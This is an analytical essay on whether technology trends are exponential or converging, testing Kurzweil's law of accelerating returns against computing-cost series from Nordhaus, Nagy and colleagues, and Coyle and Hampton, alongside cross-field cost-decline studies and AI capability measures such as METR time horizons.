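# Are exponential trends in technology converging, and how do forecasters tell when a growth curve bends?

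## Growth curves, and what "convergence" and "knee" can mean

Accelerating change is the idea that technology improves at an ever faster pace, along a curve regular enough for forecasters to extrapolate. Popular writers on the subject usually claim that computing, biology, energy and other fields each grow exponentially, by a constant percentage a year, that these trends are converging, and that the curve has now reached its "knee", the point after which change becomes explosive.

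In *The Singularity Is Near*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) wrote that the capacity of information technology was beginning to reach the knee, as was the pace at which one basic technical approach replaces another. He expected growth to look almost vertical before the middle of the century. Convergence is more central to a later book, *The Future Is Faster Than You Think*, in which the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and the journalist Steven Kotler ask what happens when artificial intelligence (AI), robotics, virtual reality, digital biology and sensors converge with 3D printing, blockchain and global high-speed networks.

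Nobody can test the claim in this form. "Exponential" has an exact meaning, but popular writing often uses the word loosely. "Convergence" has at least four meanings and "knee" at least three, and the same data can support the claim under one meaning and contradict it under another.

### Four curves

The formula for exponential growth is y = a·e^(rt), where a is the starting value, t is time in years, e is about 2.718, and r is the growth rate, which is the speed of increase divided by the present size. Because r is constant, the doubling time T is constant too, and equals ln 2 / r, or about 0.693 / r.

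A quantity that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year. If it doubles every two years, the factor is 2^(1/2) = 1.414, or growth of about 41% a year. This is less than 50% because the second year's growth builds on the first year's. Doubling every ten years is only 7.2% growth a year, and doubling every seven months multiplies the quantity by 3.3 each year.

On an ordinary chart axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts, and an exponential curve gets steeper and steeper. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the formula gives ln y = ln a + rt, which is a straight line with slope r. Forecasters look for bends on logarithmic charts because any departure from exponential growth appears there as a departure from a straight line.

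In superexponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises over time. A simple case is y = a·e^(rt + st²), with s above zero, where the growth rate r + 2st rises by 2s every year. Suppose the rate starts at 0.35, which doubles the quantity about every two years, and rises by 0.035 a year. After a decade the quantity is doubling about every year and has grown about 190-fold, compared with 33-fold if the rate had stayed at 0.35. On a logarithmic chart, the curve bends upward.

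Popular accounts tend to blur these two curves. Kurzweil wrote that the pace of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. His figure holds if each decade is counted at its final pace, which gives 20,460 years. But a pace that doubles every decade is a plain exponential, growing 7.2% a year. The yearly gain gets larger while the percentage stays the same. Kurzweil separately makes the stronger claim of "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and his example is the price-performance of computing.

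Hyperbolic growth is an extreme kind of superexponential growth. Its simplest formula is y = C/(t* − t), where C is a constant and y goes to infinity at the finite date t*. If t* lies 40 years ahead, the first doubling takes 20 years, the next 10, then 5, then 2.5, and infinitely many doublings fit into the 40 years. Neither an exponential nor a double exponential reaches infinity in finite time, and Kurzweil grants that growth rates in the forecast stay finite.

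Hyperbolas fit some long historical records. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) describes world population from the year 1 to 1958 as hyperbolic. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette found that both population and economic output had grown faster than exponentially for most of known history, on curves that would both reach infinity in 2052, give or take ten years. But the growth rate of population peaked in 1970, about eighty years before that date, when the formula requires it to keep rising. A fitted curve that reaches infinity on some date is best read as a sign that the formula will fail before then.

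A hyperbola is also hard to recognise long before t*. With t* a century away, growth runs at about 1% a year. Ten years later it runs at 1.1%, and ordinary noise in the data could hide the difference. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) relies on this ambiguity, treating today's exponential trends as fully consistent with a model that goes to infinity in finite time.

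The logistic curve, or S-curve, has the formula y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t0))), where K is the ceiling and t0 is the date when y reaches half the ceiling. The curve is steepest at this point, called the inflection point, and flattens afterwards. The proportional growth rate is r(1 − y/K), which starts close to r and shrinks towards zero as y approaches K.

Kurzweil's illustration of exponential growth has such a ceiling. Lily pads on a lake double every few days, and the lake's owner goes on holiday when they cover less than 1% of the water. By the time the owner returns, the pads have doubled seven times, a 128-fold increase, and cover the whole lake. The parable ends at the point where the doubling must stop because no open water is left, and real lily pads would have slowed down earlier.

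A logistic curve is hard to distinguish from an exponential while the curve is still far below its ceiling. If it doubles every two years at first, it takes 6.9 years to grow from 1% to 10% of the ceiling, about three months longer than the 6.6 years a pure exponential would take.

| Curve | Formula | Growth rate | Ordinary scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | y = a·e^(rt) | r, constant | Ever steeper | Straight line |
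| Superexponential (one case) | y = a·e^(rt + st²) | r + 2st, rising | Ever steeper, and sooner | Bends upward |
| Hyperbolic | y = C/(t* − t) | 1/(t* − t), rising without limit | Vertical at t* | Bends upward, vertical at t* |
| Logistic | y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t0))) | r(1 − y/K), falling to zero | S-shape | Nearly straight, then bends down to flat |

### Four claims under the word "convergence"

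One claim is that successive technologies form a single long exponential. Each technological paradigm, meaning one basic way of doing a job, such as vacuum tubes or integrated circuits for computing, follows its own S-curve, and a new paradigm takes over as the old one flattens. This is the core of Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns". A chain of S-curves can add up to an exponential, but only if the ceilings rise in step with the time between takeovers. If each ceiling is 100 times the last and a takeover comes every 13.3 years, the chain as a whole doubles every two years. If takeovers come every 20 years instead, it doubles every three years.

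Testing this claim requires one measure of performance, such as calculations per second per dollar, recorded across several paradigms. A straight line on a logarithmic scale that continues as one paradigm replaces another supports the claim. Different slopes for each paradigm, or long flat stretches between them, count against it. A line that is straight only for a favourable choice of machines is not convincing evidence.

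A different claim is that growth rates in separate fields are drawing together. To test this, a forecaster compares the yearly improvement of many fields at two or more dates and checks whether the spread between them has shrunk. Exponential growth in every field is not enough, because steady exponentials with different rates move further apart every year. A field improving by 41% a year gains 32-fold in a decade, while one improving by 10% a year gains 2.6-fold. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), an online collection of short essays, Kurzweil wrote that the power and price-performance of information-based technologies roughly doubled every year, and that this held for a wide range of technologies besides computers. That describes a shared rate at one time, but showing that rates have drawn together would also require evidence that they used to differ more.

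Writers who say technologies "feed" one another usually mean that progress in one field raises the growth rate of others. If so, the receiving field should show a trend break, a date at which its underlying growth rate changes, soon after it adopted the new tools. Similar fields that did not adopt them should show no such break. The claim fails for a pair of fields if the receiving field kept its old growth rate while the tools improved a thousandfold, or if it sped up before the tools arrived.

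Two things can be mistaken for this kind of acceleration. A new tool may halve costs once, which shifts the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. Or a field may adopt an exponentially improving technology and move to a higher but still constant growth rate. If the field's output is the product of its own improvement, which grows at a rate of 0.10, and imported computing power, which grows at 0.35, the combined rate is 0.45. The line becomes steeper when the field adopts computing and is straight after that.

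Continued acceleration requires a feedback loop, in which technologies speed up each other's growth. Suppose two technologies, x and y, each have a growth rate proportional to the level of the other, so that both grow at the speed kxy, where k is a constant. If they start equal, each grows at kx², and the resulting curve is a hyperbola. Johansen and Sornette made the same point with a model that couples population, capital, research and technology, in which population can accelerate dramatically even though none of the parts would do so in isolation. The mathematics is sound, but it takes data to establish whether actual fields are coupled this tightly in both directions.

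The remaining claim is that fields merge in their methods or products. For example, biologists use machine learning, and a telephone contains a camera, a radio and a satellite receiver. A growing share of patents, papers or products that combine previously separate fields would support this claim, and a flat or falling share would count against it. Much of what Diamandis and Kotler describe fits this claim, which is the easiest of the four to illustrate.

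It is also the weakest, because merging does not constrain growth rates. A drone might have a processor that improves by 41% a year and a battery that improves by 5%. The two technologies have fully merged, since the drone needs both to fly. After ten years the processor is 32 times better and the battery 1.6 times better. Their growth rates are as far apart as they were at the start, neither part has sped up the other, and no succession of paradigms has formed a long exponential. Flight time, which depends heavily on the battery, has improved slowly. Even a long list of such products would not be evidence that anything is accelerating.

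### Three meanings of "knee"

Kurzweil defines the knee as "the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable", and illustrates it with an ordinary-scale chart on which the line lies flat along the bottom and then turns up. This kind of knee is an effect of the chart, and its position depends on the range of the axes. The growth rate is the same on both sides, so a quantity that grows by 41% a year before the apparent turn also grows by 41% a year after it. When a trend becomes noticeable may matter a good deal to a lake owner or an investor, but it is no reason to expect the process itself to change. Kurzweil nevertheless writes in his next sentence that the trend becomes explosive shortly afterwards.

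Others use "knee" to mean an actual rise in the growth rate. On a logarithmic scale, the line gets steeper at a trend break, and the slope ratio (the slope after the break divided by the slope before it) is above 1. If a doubling time falls from two years to one, the slope ratio is 2 and yearly growth rises from 41% to 100%. An exponential has a constant growth rate and so cannot have this kind of knee, which means that anyone who claims one is claiming that the old exponential has ended.

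Engineers often use "knee" to mean the opposite, the point where a curve starts to level off. The knee of an electrical transformer, for instance, is the point where its core begins to saturate and each further increase in input adds less output. On a growth curve, the knee is where a logistic begins to fall visibly below the exponential it resembled, and its line on a logarithmic scale bends down.

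A claim such as "AI has reached the knee of the curve" could mean that growth will continue at the old rate, continue at a higher rate, or slow down. A logarithmic chart can usually distinguish these possibilities if it has enough data on both sides of the supposed knee.

### Two measures of AI progress

Two measures of AI provide the fullest recent data on such bends. Both are based on the logistic curve, with something other than time on the horizontal axis.

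The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is a single score for an AI model, estimated from its results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which places model capability and benchmark difficulty on one scale and assumes that a model scores about 50% on a benchmark when the two are equal. Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 150 to GPT-5, a 2025 model, so only differences between scores, and changes in the slope of scores over time, are meaningful.

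The time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR, is the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, human experts first establish how long each task takes, and AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a logistic curve of success against task length to find the length at which the chance of success is 50%. The time horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it can work unattended.

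A straight line means different things for the time horizon and the ECI. The time horizon is measured in minutes and hours, and METR found that an exponential fitted it much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did for models released between early 2019 and March 2025. The ECI behaves more like the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, so a steady 15 points a year would have meant an eightfold longer horizon every year. Linear growth in the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

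The correspondence is loose, partly because multiplying task length by the same factor is not always equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found the step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

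## Judging whether successive computing technologies form one exponential

Computing offers the best test of the claim that successive technologies form one long exponential, because the record is long and the improvement enormous. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) supports the claim with a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The chart shows, on a logarithmic scale, how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy after adjusting for inflation.

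Kurzweil sorted the machines into five paradigms: electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 US census, wartime machines built from relays (electrically operated switches), vacuum-tube computers, computers built from separate transistors, and integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, covers only integrated circuits. By Kurzweil's count, a new paradigm with its own S-curve had already replaced the previous one at least four times.

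Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000, so the points did not fall on a straight line. Kurzweil takes these shrinking doubling times as evidence of double exponential growth, which he believes continued through the changes of paradigm.

### Kurzweil's equations

The clearest version of the theory is the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). It uses V for computing power, in calculations per second per unit of cost, and W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a speed proportional to power:

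V = c1·W

dW/dt = c2·V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c1·c2·W. Knowledge therefore grows as a plain exponential, W = W0·e^(c1·c2·t), where W0 is the starting stock. Computing power grows at the same constant rate, c1·c2.

To get the upward bend, Kurzweil adds the resources that society spends on computing, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially too, so that N = c3·e^(c4·t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V:

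dW/dt = c2·N·V = c1·c2·c3·e^(c4·t)·W

The growth rate of W is everything in front of W on the right-hand side, and it rises exponentially. The solution is ln W = ln W0 + (c1·c2·c3/c4)·(e^(c4·t) − 1), a double exponential. (The 2001 essay has a slip at this step. Its printed solution multiplies out to a constant raised to the power t², and in that formula the growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year, not by a fixed percentage.)

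W grows as a plain exponential only if the power of W in the feedback is exactly 1. Suppose dW/dt = k·W^a, with W starting at 1 and k at 0.35. If a is 1, W grows about 1,100-fold in 20 years. If a is 0.9, it grows 200-fold, and the growth rate falls from 0.35 to 0.21 by the end. If a is 1.1, it grows 170,000-fold and reaches infinity before year 29. Kurzweil considers values above 1 but rejects them because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because the data look like a double exponential. He does not discuss values below 1, where each advance makes the next one relatively harder. He calls his assumption conservative, since innovations tend to multiply one another's effects.

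The double exponential depends on growth in spending. In the model, computing power grows at a rate of c1·c2·N, where N is the budget, so doubling the budget doubles the growth rate, and a flat budget produces a plain exponential. Kurzweil also offers a derivation without spending, in which network effects add an extra W·ln W to knowledge. He chose the size of that effect partly because it produces the curve he had already seen in the data.

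Neither version of the model represents separate technologies, their limits, or the transition from one to the next. Both assume that knowledge turns into computing power at a constant rate, whatever the machines are made of. The equations therefore assume the disputed point that each new technology will arrive in time to sustain the trend. Kurzweil defends this assumption with a verbal argument. He says that technology, unlike rabbits in a new habitat, does not run out of the resources it needs to grow, because each generation provides better tools for making the next and human ingenuity keeps producing new options.

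Kurzweil also fitted a formula to the twentieth-century machines: log10 S = 6.00·(20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00, where S is calculations per second per $1,000. Under this formula, the doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. If the curve is extended, $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second around 2023, which is Kurzweil's 2005 estimate for one human brain.

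### Nordhaus's cost series

The economist William Nordhaus checked the same history with more machines. His 2001 paper, *The Progress of Computing*, used 107 devices and drew heavily on data from Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. His 2007 paper, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, expanded the set to 253 and took its post-war figures largely from army technical manuals and published performance surveys.

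No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several. He used addition time for the oldest devices, formulas combining speed, memory and word length for those from the middle of the century, and standard benchmark programs for recent machines. One unit of power is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. Errors can build up across linked tests, so he checked the index by having a 1.7 GHz Dell computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person by this direct test and 410 billion times as fast by the linked index, which is close for such a wide range.

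The cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, but almost all of the fall came after the Second World War. Mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. In a Tokyo contest in 1946, a champion abacus user beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four of five events. A statistical test for a change of slope found that the trend most likely broke in 1944, though the data were not enough to distinguish that year from the years around it.

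The table compares how long costs took to halve, calculated from Nordhaus's growth rates, with the doubling times from Kurzweil's formula.

| Period | Halving time of cost, Nordhaus | Doubling time at mid-period, Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | No clear decline | 3.0 years (in 1925) |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
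| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

On a double exponential, the times should shorten in every row. But Nordhaus's times lengthen for three decades after World War II and then drop sharply. He could not explain the slowdown.

The breaks also line up poorly with the paradigms. Two accelerations were statistically significant, one from 1945 and one from 1985. The first coincided with the change from mechanical calculators to electronic computers, but the second came in the middle of the microprocessor era. Nordhaus remarks that the huge gains of the three decades to 2006 came from improving one underlying technology without changing its basic design. Relay machines, which Kurzweil counts as a full paradigm, appear in Nordhaus's data only from 1939 to 1944, which is too short a period to fit an S-curve.

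Part of Kurzweil's case holds up. The 2001 draft found that once electronic computers arrived, costs kept falling with hardly a pause as transistors replaced tubes and chips replaced separate transistors. But these transitions belong to a period of fast progress that began in the 1940s. The draft found almost no progress in the mechanical age, and the record before the 1940s shows little sign of the same process running more slowly.

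Nordhaus's figures also allow a rough check on the spending equation. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000. If the resources for computing rose even in that proportion, Kurzweil's growth rate should have risen about 23-fold. The measured rate rose from 45% a year in the first post-war decade to 61% after 1995 (both as logarithmic rates). Some factor missing from the model must have offset nearly all of the effect of the extra spending.

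### Faster than exponential, but on which curve?

A smooth double exponential and a single jump to a faster rate can look alike, since both produce shorter doubling times later. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tried to tell them apart in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They used six series that Koh and Magee had compiled, covering data storage, data transmission and calculation speed, each measured both with and without cost. Five of the six reach back into the nineteenth century. They kept only record-setting points, which no earlier technology had matched.

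Their main model contains a shape parameter, λ, which makes the curve an ordinary exponential at zero and hyperbolic below zero. The model also allows errors to persist from year to year, because a technology that is ahead of trend one year will probably be ahead the next. In all six series λ was significantly below zero, so the researchers rejected the plain exponential.

They then fitted two alternatives to the hyperbola, Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of plain exponentials joined at a break. They compared the curves using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. But the differences were too small to decide between the curves, which almost coincide over the period with data and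 diverge wildly after it.

People on both sides often use this result, but they should not. Growth over the whole period was faster than exponential, as Kurzweil said, but a flat stretch before the war and a steep one after it, as Nordhaus's break suggests, would produce the same result. The test also cannot show that doubling times were still shrinking at the end of the period, because one bend in the 1940s can be enough to reject a straight line over a century of data. Nagy and colleagues warn that their fits describe the past and may predict badly, and they decline to interpret their estimated break dates as technological revolutions.

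### Tuomi on Moore's law

Ilkka Tuomi, then a researcher at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Seville, challenged the best-known part of the evidence, Moore's Law. His paper *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) traced how a remark about the cheapest way to manufacture chips grew into a law about processor performance, then about the economics of computing, and finally about social development. The economist Arnold Kling, in *The Pessimist*, quoted a summary stating that "Strictly speaking there is no such Law". Tuomi held that none of the popular versions matched the data, and *Does Moore's Law Still Hold True?* reported this finding to a wider public. He argued that writers had smoothed out irregularities in the history as they retold it.

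The charge about shifting definitions is easy to confirm. Nordhaus says Moore revisited his law in the 1970s and forecast a doubling every 18 months, while Kurzweil and Nagy et al. both say the revised figure was two years. Over two decades, an 18-month doubling yields about 10,000-fold growth and a two-year doubling about 1,000-fold, a tenfold difference that makes the law hard to refute.

Kurzweil answers this kind of objection by arguing that Moore's law is the wrong thing to test. He had written in 2001 that it covers only transistors on a chip of fixed size, that it is itself an S-curve, and that the proper measure is computing speed per unit of cost, which also reflects cleverer circuit design and better use of memory. On this view, the longer trend could hold even if Tuomi is right about every version of Moore's law.

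The answer is fair for transistor counts, but speed per dollar also has to be defined, so Tuomi's point still applies. When Nordhaus compared two standard tests on the same 30 personal computers over 11 months, one showed performance per dollar improving at 24% a year and the other at 38%. A discrepancy of that size hardly matters when the total change is a trillionfold, but it matters a great deal when judging whether growth has sped up in the past decade.

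### Lanier and the selection of points

In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2001), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck by choosing points that fit the curves he wants", both in the computing chart and in his charts of historical milestones. He pointed out that a pessimist could plot Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and the failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was inexorably winding down. He also objected to putting mechanical calculators and silicon chips on one line as though they were a single phenomenon. In his view, history contains many exponential processes, each local and bounded, that other processes interrupt or absorb.

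Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that adding more machines to the chart makes the trends clearer. He asked whether Lanier really imagined that some calculating device from about 1901 had better price-performance than the devices of 2001. He wrote that the added machines reveal a cascade of S-curves, and that pressure to find a new paradigm grows as the old one's limits become apparent. For example, transistors came along when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes without losing the vacuum.

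His question about 1901 shows only that computers improved, which Lanier had not denied and which any rising curve would show. The claim about adding points is better because it can be checked, and Nordhaus in effect checked it. With 253 machines instead of 49, there was still no doubt about the enormous overall gain, but the data now showed a break in the 1940s and a slower period later, rather than a smooth acceleration.

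The early points, which fix the slope of the first half of Kurzweil's curve, are also the least reliable. When Nordhaus tried to verify the 18 oldest systems in the data he had inherited, he found at least partial performance data for ten and nothing reliable for the other eight. Inquiries to the compilers about their methods "produced no useful responses". Estimates for a single early machine differed by up to a factor of three, equivalent to nearly five years of progress at Kurzweil's pre-war rate. Machines of the same date also varied far more in cost per calculation a century ago than by 2000, so the choice of which machines to plot affects this part of the curve most.

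Even with carefully collected data, the chart's design creates a further problem. The investor Steve Jurvetson, defending Kurzweil's curve in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), wrote that each dot stands for an attempt to build the best computer with the tools of the day. A chart of the best machines leaves out technologies that never took the lead. Suppose an old technology is stuck at a performance of 100, and five possible successors start at 1 in the same year and double annually. Four level off at 5, 10, 30 and 80. The fifth keeps going and passes 100 after about six and a half years. Only the fifth appears on the chart, and it enters at the level where the old technology left off.

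The join is therefore continuous by construction. New technologies usually start out worse than the ones they replace, but the chart leaves out that period and the four failures, so a reader could easily conclude that successors always turn up. The six-year wait does remain visible as a flat stretch, so a chart of record-setters that stays straight through several handovers is still some evidence that the successors came on time. Nagy and colleagues had a good practical reason to use record-setters, which gave them a well-defined series without tracking every technology, but such a series cannot show how often the search for a successor fails.

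Selection also affects which fields people chart, and computing attracts charts like Kurzweil's because its growth continued. In his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil accepted that transportation was "resting at the top of an S-curve", and explained that communication technology now met many of the needs that travel used to meet. He may be right, but this means that a new paradigm arrives only when demand is strong enough. If supporters of the theory can explain after the fact why no new paradigm took over, the theory gives less assurance that one will next time.

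### The next handover

Kurzweil forecast that Moore's law would end no later than 2019 and that a sixth paradigm, computing in three dimensions, would continue the trend. In 2001 he called this successor obvious and listed carbon nanotubes, three-dimensional silicon chips, optical computing and DNA computing among the candidates.

Four successful handovers from one computing technology to the next are weak evidence that a fifth will succeed. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a few trials, gives a 5/6 chance of success after four successes in four trials. The rule assumes that failures were counted too, so 5/6 is too high for a chart that includes only successful technologies. The successor must also arrive on time to keep the trend going. And Nordhaus's record contains only two handovers that kept up a fast trend, from tubes to transistors and from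 transistors to chips.

More recent prices show that progress in the fifth paradigm has slowed. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, applied Nordhaus's approach to central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in computers, up to 2022. They matched chip prices to scores on four industry benchmarks. Averaged over the benchmarks, the halving time for the cost of computation was 1.5 years in 2000–2005, 3.4 years in 2005–2015, and 21 years in 2015–2022. The last figure exaggerates the slowdown because costs rose on one benchmark, perhaps because of demand from AI and the pandemic chip shortages. On the two benchmarks that measure how much work a chip completes in a given time, which suit modern chips with many processing cores, the halving time was six to seven years.

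The paper fixed its break dates in advance, choosing 2005 because chips could by then no longer run faster without overheating, and 2015 to space the periods evenly. The results show that price declines slowed, but not that anything in particular happened in 2015. The sample also leans towards servers.

Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations in parallel and now run most AI, did better. Using price data from Epoch AI, Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of GPU computation halved every 2.1 years from 2006 to 2015, but only every 3.7 years from 2015 to 2022 (with a margin of error of roughly 2.7 to 6 years). Moving work from CPUs to GPUs made up for part of the slowdown. But GPUs are a specialised kind of integrated circuit, so they still belong to the fifth paradigm.

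Kurzweil's formula implies that calculations per dollar doubled every year or so between 2006 and 2022, an improvement of more than 50,000-fold, whereas the GPU rates compound to about 70-fold. The GPU figures hold the number format fixed, so they leave out gains from the less precise arithmetic common in AI training. Those gains would have to be around 800-fold to close the gap.

Up to 2022, no sixth paradigm had restored the old rate. Computing prices were still falling fast by the standards of almost any other industry, and a new kind of hardware could speed up the decline again, as electronics did in the 1940s. The total computing power available for AI has grown much faster than performance per dollar, because buyers keep adding chips. In Kurzweil's model, this is growth in N, which should make V, performance per dollar, grow faster. But V grew more slowly from 2015 to 2022, as demand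 for AI computing surged.

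## Judging whether growth in different fields is converging

Computing is the strongest case for a long exponential trend, but even its growth rate rose in the 1940s and fell after about 2005. The wider claim about convergence is that biology, energy, materials and medicine now follow growth curves like computing's, and that the fields make one another grow faster.

### The claim, from 2002 to 2026

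In 2002 the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce issued *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report on nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Its editors, Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, expected the four fields to merge because all would come to work on matter at the same tiny scale. The report's forecasts included direct communication from the brain, which might sometimes replace speech. Most of these claims are about the fields merging rather than how fast each one grows.

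Diamandis and Kotler (2026), in *We Are as Gods*, go much further. Once a technology becomes digital, they write, "Every doubling in computing power feeds a doubling in that technology's capability", and the gains then help to improve computing. They expect progress to accelerate even faster where several such curves meet.

Their claim about doublings is more precise than most writing of this kind, and data can check two of its consequences. Every digitised field should improve at computing's rate, so growth rates should converge. Computing should also speed up, because the gains flow back to it. They say that computing power grew tenfold a year between 2012 and 2022, or ten-billion-fold over the decade. They are presumably counting the total computing used for AI, because the price of a GPU calculation took two to four years to halve in that period. On either measure, they would need to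 show fields outside computing that kept pace.

Their main example is PRIMA, a retinal implant two millimetres wide that works with a camera mounted on glasses. In a trial with 32 legally blind people, average eyesight improved from 20/450 to 20/160. The result is impressive and the device combines several fields, but we can't measure a growth rate from a single trial.

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, objected to extending one field's growth curve to others. He accepted that Moore's law had described semiconductors well, partly because the industry adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to meet it. But he argued that enthusiasts had applied the curve to nanotechnology, biotechnology and cognitive science without showing that those fields followed it. For example, people could send 2 bits a minute from brain to computer in 2002 and 40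 bits a minute, or five letters, in 2006. Enthusiasts concluded that the link would be as fast as speech by 2020.

Many kinds of curve can fit two measurements. A straight line through them gives 173 bits a minute in 2020, or about 22 letters. An exponential gives 1.4 million bits a minute, or about 180,000 letters, roughly the length of a short novel. Speech, at several hundred letters a minute, falls between the two.

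Nordmann also argued that progress had slowed, because his grandmother's lifetime brought electric light, cars, aircraft and antibiotics, while his own brought mainly computers. This part of the article is weaker because he picked the inventions himself, so Lanier's complaint about Kurzweil's choice of points applies to him too.

### Do growth rates draw together?

The data go against Nordmann on the shape of the curves. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs for 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals, solar panels and beer, each over 10 to 39 consecutive years. Costs generally fell roughly exponentially, although some of the fits were poor. The researchers quote Bill Gates's remark that exponential improvement is rare and that information technology has misled people about it. They conclude instead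 that exponential improvement is common, and that information technology is unusual only in how fast it improves.

Growth in a new field will often follow a straight line on a logarithmic chart, as enthusiasts expect, but it is a mistake to expect the line to be as steep as computing's.

The same study suggests that costs can fall at different rates because production grows at different rates. Under Wright's law, a rule from 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. This rule forecast costs only slightly better than a plain exponential in time, because production itself grew exponentially in nearly every case. If each doubling of total production cuts costs by 20%, a technology that doubles its total every two years gets about 11% cheaper each year, while one that doubles it every ten years gets about 2% cheaper.

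In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) estimated the rates for 66 technologies, mostly from the same database, and then used them to test a forecasting model. The table converts some of their estimates into yearly percentages and halving times.

| Technology | Years of data | Yearly change in cost | Halving time of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% | 10 months |
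| Hard disks | 20 | −44% | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 1.4 years |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 37 | −36% | 1.5 years |
| Laser diodes | 13 | −30% | 1.9 years |
| Solar panels | 34 | −10% | 7 years |
| Polystyrene | 26 | −6% | 12 years |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 20 | −4% | 17 years |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −2% | About 35 years |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +14% | Cost rose |

Costs fell by 30% a year or more for the five technologies at the top, and by no more than about 11% a year for the other 61. This gives some support to Kurzweil's statement that information-based technologies share a rate, though only DNA sequencing halved in cost every year. It doesn't support the idea that energy, chemicals or food have joined them. The figures understate progress in products that got better as well as cheaper, such as televisions, because they measure only cost per unit.

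Christopher Magee's group at MIT found a similarly wide range of growth rates when they measured performance. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) fitted exponentials to 28 fields in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* and found a good fit in every one. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) reports that the rates ran from 3% to 65% a year across 71 measures.

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), a later paper from the same group, uses patents to estimate rates for fields that nobody had measured. It covers 97% of US patents and infers each field's rate from how central its patents are in the citation network. The estimates run from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for network management software. The top figure deserves caution because it is far above 65%, the highest rate among the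 28 measured fields. The ranking still makes sense, since most of the fastest fields are software.

These studies give each field a single average rate over its whole record, so they cannot directly test whether the spread in rates is shrinking. The best available evidence is that the rates seem to hold steady; *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) describes them as roughly independent of time. *Decomposition and Analysis of Technological domains for better understanding of Technological Structure* (2016) draws the business lesson that a technology improving much faster than its competitor will almost always end up dominating the market. If each field keeps its own rate, the spread in rates stays the same and the fields move apart in performance.

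Fields that improve at different exponential rates move apart quickly. If two fields start level and one improves by 5% a year and the other by 40%, after ten years the slow field is 1.6 times as good as at the start and the fast one 29 times as good. After 20 years, they are 2.7 and 837 times as good, so the fast field is ahead by a factor of 315. Even if the slow field's growth rate climbed steadily to match the fast one's over those 20 years, it would finish behind by a factor of 18. To catch up, it would then have to grow faster than the other field for a long time.

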